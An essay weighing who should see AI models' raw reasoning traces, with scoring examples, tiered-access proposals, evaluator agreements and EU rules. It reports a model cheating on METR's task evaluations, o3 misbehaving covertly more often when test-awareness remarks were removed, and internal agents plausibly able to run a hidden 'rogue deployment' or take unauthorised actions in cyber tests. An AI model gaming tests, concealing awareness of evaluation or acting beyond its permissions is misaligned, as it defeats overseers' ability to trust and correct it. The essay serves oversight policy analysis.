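| Company assistant, read by the company | 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Open-weight model, read by someone who runs it | 10 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 |

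A mathematics tutor's reasoning contains little that could hurt anyone, so even a small advantage over the summary justifies showing the raw reasoning. That advantage may be very small. In Anthropic's greatest common divisor example, the summary includes every step of the calculation, and if summaries kept 95% of the benefit, the summary would come out ahead of the raw reasoning, 4.65 to 4.5. On harder problems, a summary can hide that the model remembered the answer, which a teacher would want to know. The main harm is probably distillation, which a school could avoid by using an open-weight model, whose reasoning is already available to rivals.

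The case for hiding the raw trace is strongest for the general chatbot. If it can give someone enough help with biology or hacking to cause serious harm, the harm done by a few malicious readers can outweigh the benefit to everyone else. Whether to show a summary then depends on the quality of the filter. If *l* were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the summary would be worth −1 and the provider should show nothing. Redacting only the dangerous parts of the trace would still leave the rest open to distillation.

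In the bicycle shop, the reasoning may be mostly about the discount limit, so a summary could keep more of the harm than of the benefit. The customer should then get either the raw trace or nothing, and with these numbers showing nothing is better. The shop wrote the instructions, so it loses no secret by seeing them in the trace, and it badly needs to know if its assistant lies to customers. Yet the main commercial providers give the shop at most a summary, which protects the providers against distillation but doesn't protect the shop.

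*H* is zero by definition for someone who runs an open-weight model, because that person can read the trace anyway. The developer has to consider the harm before publishing the weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss adversarially to see how dangerous a malicious person could make it in areas such as biology and cyber attacks, and asked outsiders to review the methods.

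This doesn't extend to the customers of a shop that runs its assistant on gpt-oss. They can download the model but not the shop's instructions or customer records, so a displayed trace could still harm the shop and its other customers. Software can make it easier to keep raw reasoning hidden. Pydantic's library for building AI agents stores the raw reasoning from such models apart from the field that normally holds displayable reasoning, and Pydantic cites OpenAI's guidance as the reason.

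### Why capability raises both sides

*H* is larger for more capable models because the technical details in their reasoning are more likely to be correct and harder to find elsewhere. Their reasoning is also worth more to a rival. But oversight becomes more valuable, since people give these models longer tasks with more at stake, and the results alone may not reveal misbehaviour.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the length of the software tasks Sol could complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider either number reliable, but the gap shows how badly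 an evaluator who fails to notice cheating could misjudge a model.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators who see only answers can't run this experiment, and they might assume that o3 behaves as well when it doesn't recognise a test.

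However, the trace may give evaluators a shrinking share of what they need to know. Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in 0.8% of cases. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found unwritten signs of such awareness in 6.5%. The value of oversight may therefore grow faster than *B*, the part that the trace provides.

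Whether raw display or the summary is better depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*. If *B* doubles from 10 to 20 and *H* doubles from 2 to 4, raw display still scores higher, 16 to 13.6. If *B* doubles but *H* quadruples to 8, the summary scores higher, 13.2 to 12. Nobody knows which is growing faster for the general public. For a trusted evaluator, *B* is large and *H* can stay small, which is a good reason not to give everyone the same access.

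### A proposal for tiers

Suppose the *H* of 4 in the first example is an average over 1,000 readers, one of whom does all 4,000 units of harm. Screening that kept this person out half the time would cut the average to about 2, and raw display would then be better than a summary for the readers who got in.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed sorting readers into three tiers:

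| Readers | What they would see | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Full raw traces, with the model's confidence scores | Ethics review for sensitive subjects, removal of personal data, no redistribution or commercial use |
| Business | Restricted access under a licence priced by risk, volume and company size | Outside audits, limits on requests, watermarks to trace leaks, fines of up to 200% of the licence fee, permanent loss of access |
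| General | A concise step-by-step account, with the option of more detail | A prominent warning that the model may be wrong, regular audits, a button for reporting unclear reasoning |

Developers would check who belongs in which tier, universities would run the ethics reviews, and regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission or the EU's AI Office would punish violations. For example, a start-up building a medical diagnosis tool would need an independent ethics audit and have to tell users that the output doesn't replace professional advice.

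The proposal is sensible in outline, but several safeguards look weak. A company that pays €100,000 for a licence would risk a fine of at most €200,000, far less than the cost of developing a leading model. A watermark helps only after a leak. Chen and colleagues would forbid commercial use, but they also want academics to use the traces to develop small models, which is distillation.

For the general tier, Chen and colleagues want developers to remove "speculative detours" and repeated reasoning from what ordinary users see. That would make the text easier to read, but in the tyre example the customer needed to know about the speculation. The prominent warning they propose would tell users that the model can be wrong, but it wouldn't show them where the model was guessing.

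*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* also favours graduated access, but would give full traces to businesses that use AI in critical applications. It would give safety researchers enough data to test their methods, and give regulators decision records they can audit. This proposal is closer to the comparison above because it starts from what each reader has to check.

### Access that companies have given

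In 2025, customers could ask for raw traces. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said that developers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" could contact the sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers of Amazon's cloud service to contact their account team. Neither guide explained who qualified. It's unclear whether any customer can still get the raw trace by asking.

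Safety evaluators have had much better access. OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to GPT-5's reasoning so they could look for scheming or deliberate underperformance. They had to sign non-disclosure agreements and accept security controls, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators regardless of what they find, though some decline the payment. In one excerpt from its contracts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

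METR worked under similar terms when it received Sol's raw reasoning in 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

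Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR raw traces from their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise that began in February 2026, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence used in the public version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies let through the unwelcome conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

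Government evaluators have also had special access to reasoning, and letting a trusted attacker read it can make a system safer. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, a separate model, when it tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led to fixes. It also had other privileges, such as versions of the models that don't refuse requests, so these results can't be credited to the reasoning alone.

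Apollo wants the minimum access for every outside evaluator to include raw traces, and objects that access is still voluntary. The European code partly addresses this. Companies that sign it commit to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the traces, to check for large-scale risks. They also have to publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules or train on the tests without permission. In most cases, they can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days, which is a much stronger protection than a contract that requires the company's approval to publish.

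The code also expects companies to give outside evaluators access to traces when assessing a model's risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Exceptions include models that are about as safe as an existing one. Signing is optional, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may comply with the law in other ways. But the European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover raw traces.

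### Who gets in, and who can object

In most of these schemes, the company chooses who may check its own model for misbehaviour, so it can favour friendly evaluators without breaking any rule. Published criteria help, but they still have to be fair. The three tiers that Chen and colleagues propose also have no obvious place for journalists or curious users, even though curious users found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump.

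Some credentials will leak. If 5,000 organisations had access to raw traces and each had a 1% chance per year of leaking its key, about 50 keys would leak every year. Limits on each account would slow distillation, but someone looking for hazardous detail may need only one trace.

Vetted testers can also cause accidents. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during external cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Reading a trace can't cause this kind of accident, so a company could reasonably give more people access to traces than to models without safeguards.

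Tiered access may leave ordinary users without a way to contest a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that even a detailed log of an agent's actions may be useless to the person affected by them. For example, a travel-booking agent's log might record a booking request without showing that the traveller saw the final fare before paying. Keeping full logs isn't a good solution, because they expose private data to people who don't need it. The paper recommends access based on the reader's role and a way to extract the minimum evidence needed for a dispute.

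Users could also contest a decision by asking what would have changed it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) shows that someone with full access to a system can answer this question by rerunning part of the decision with one choice altered. It connects such questions to Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Most people affected by a decision don't have full access to the system, so a right to have the company rerun the decision may be more useful to them than a raw trace, which can leave out what determined the answer.

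To challenge the bicycle shop's refusal of a refund, a customer needs to know that the limit is 30 days, that the shop counted 41 days, and that it judged the squeaking brakes safe. The shop could give those facts in two lines, along with the name of a person who can change the decision. The customer could then argue that the brakes are dangerous, and someone at the shop could check them.
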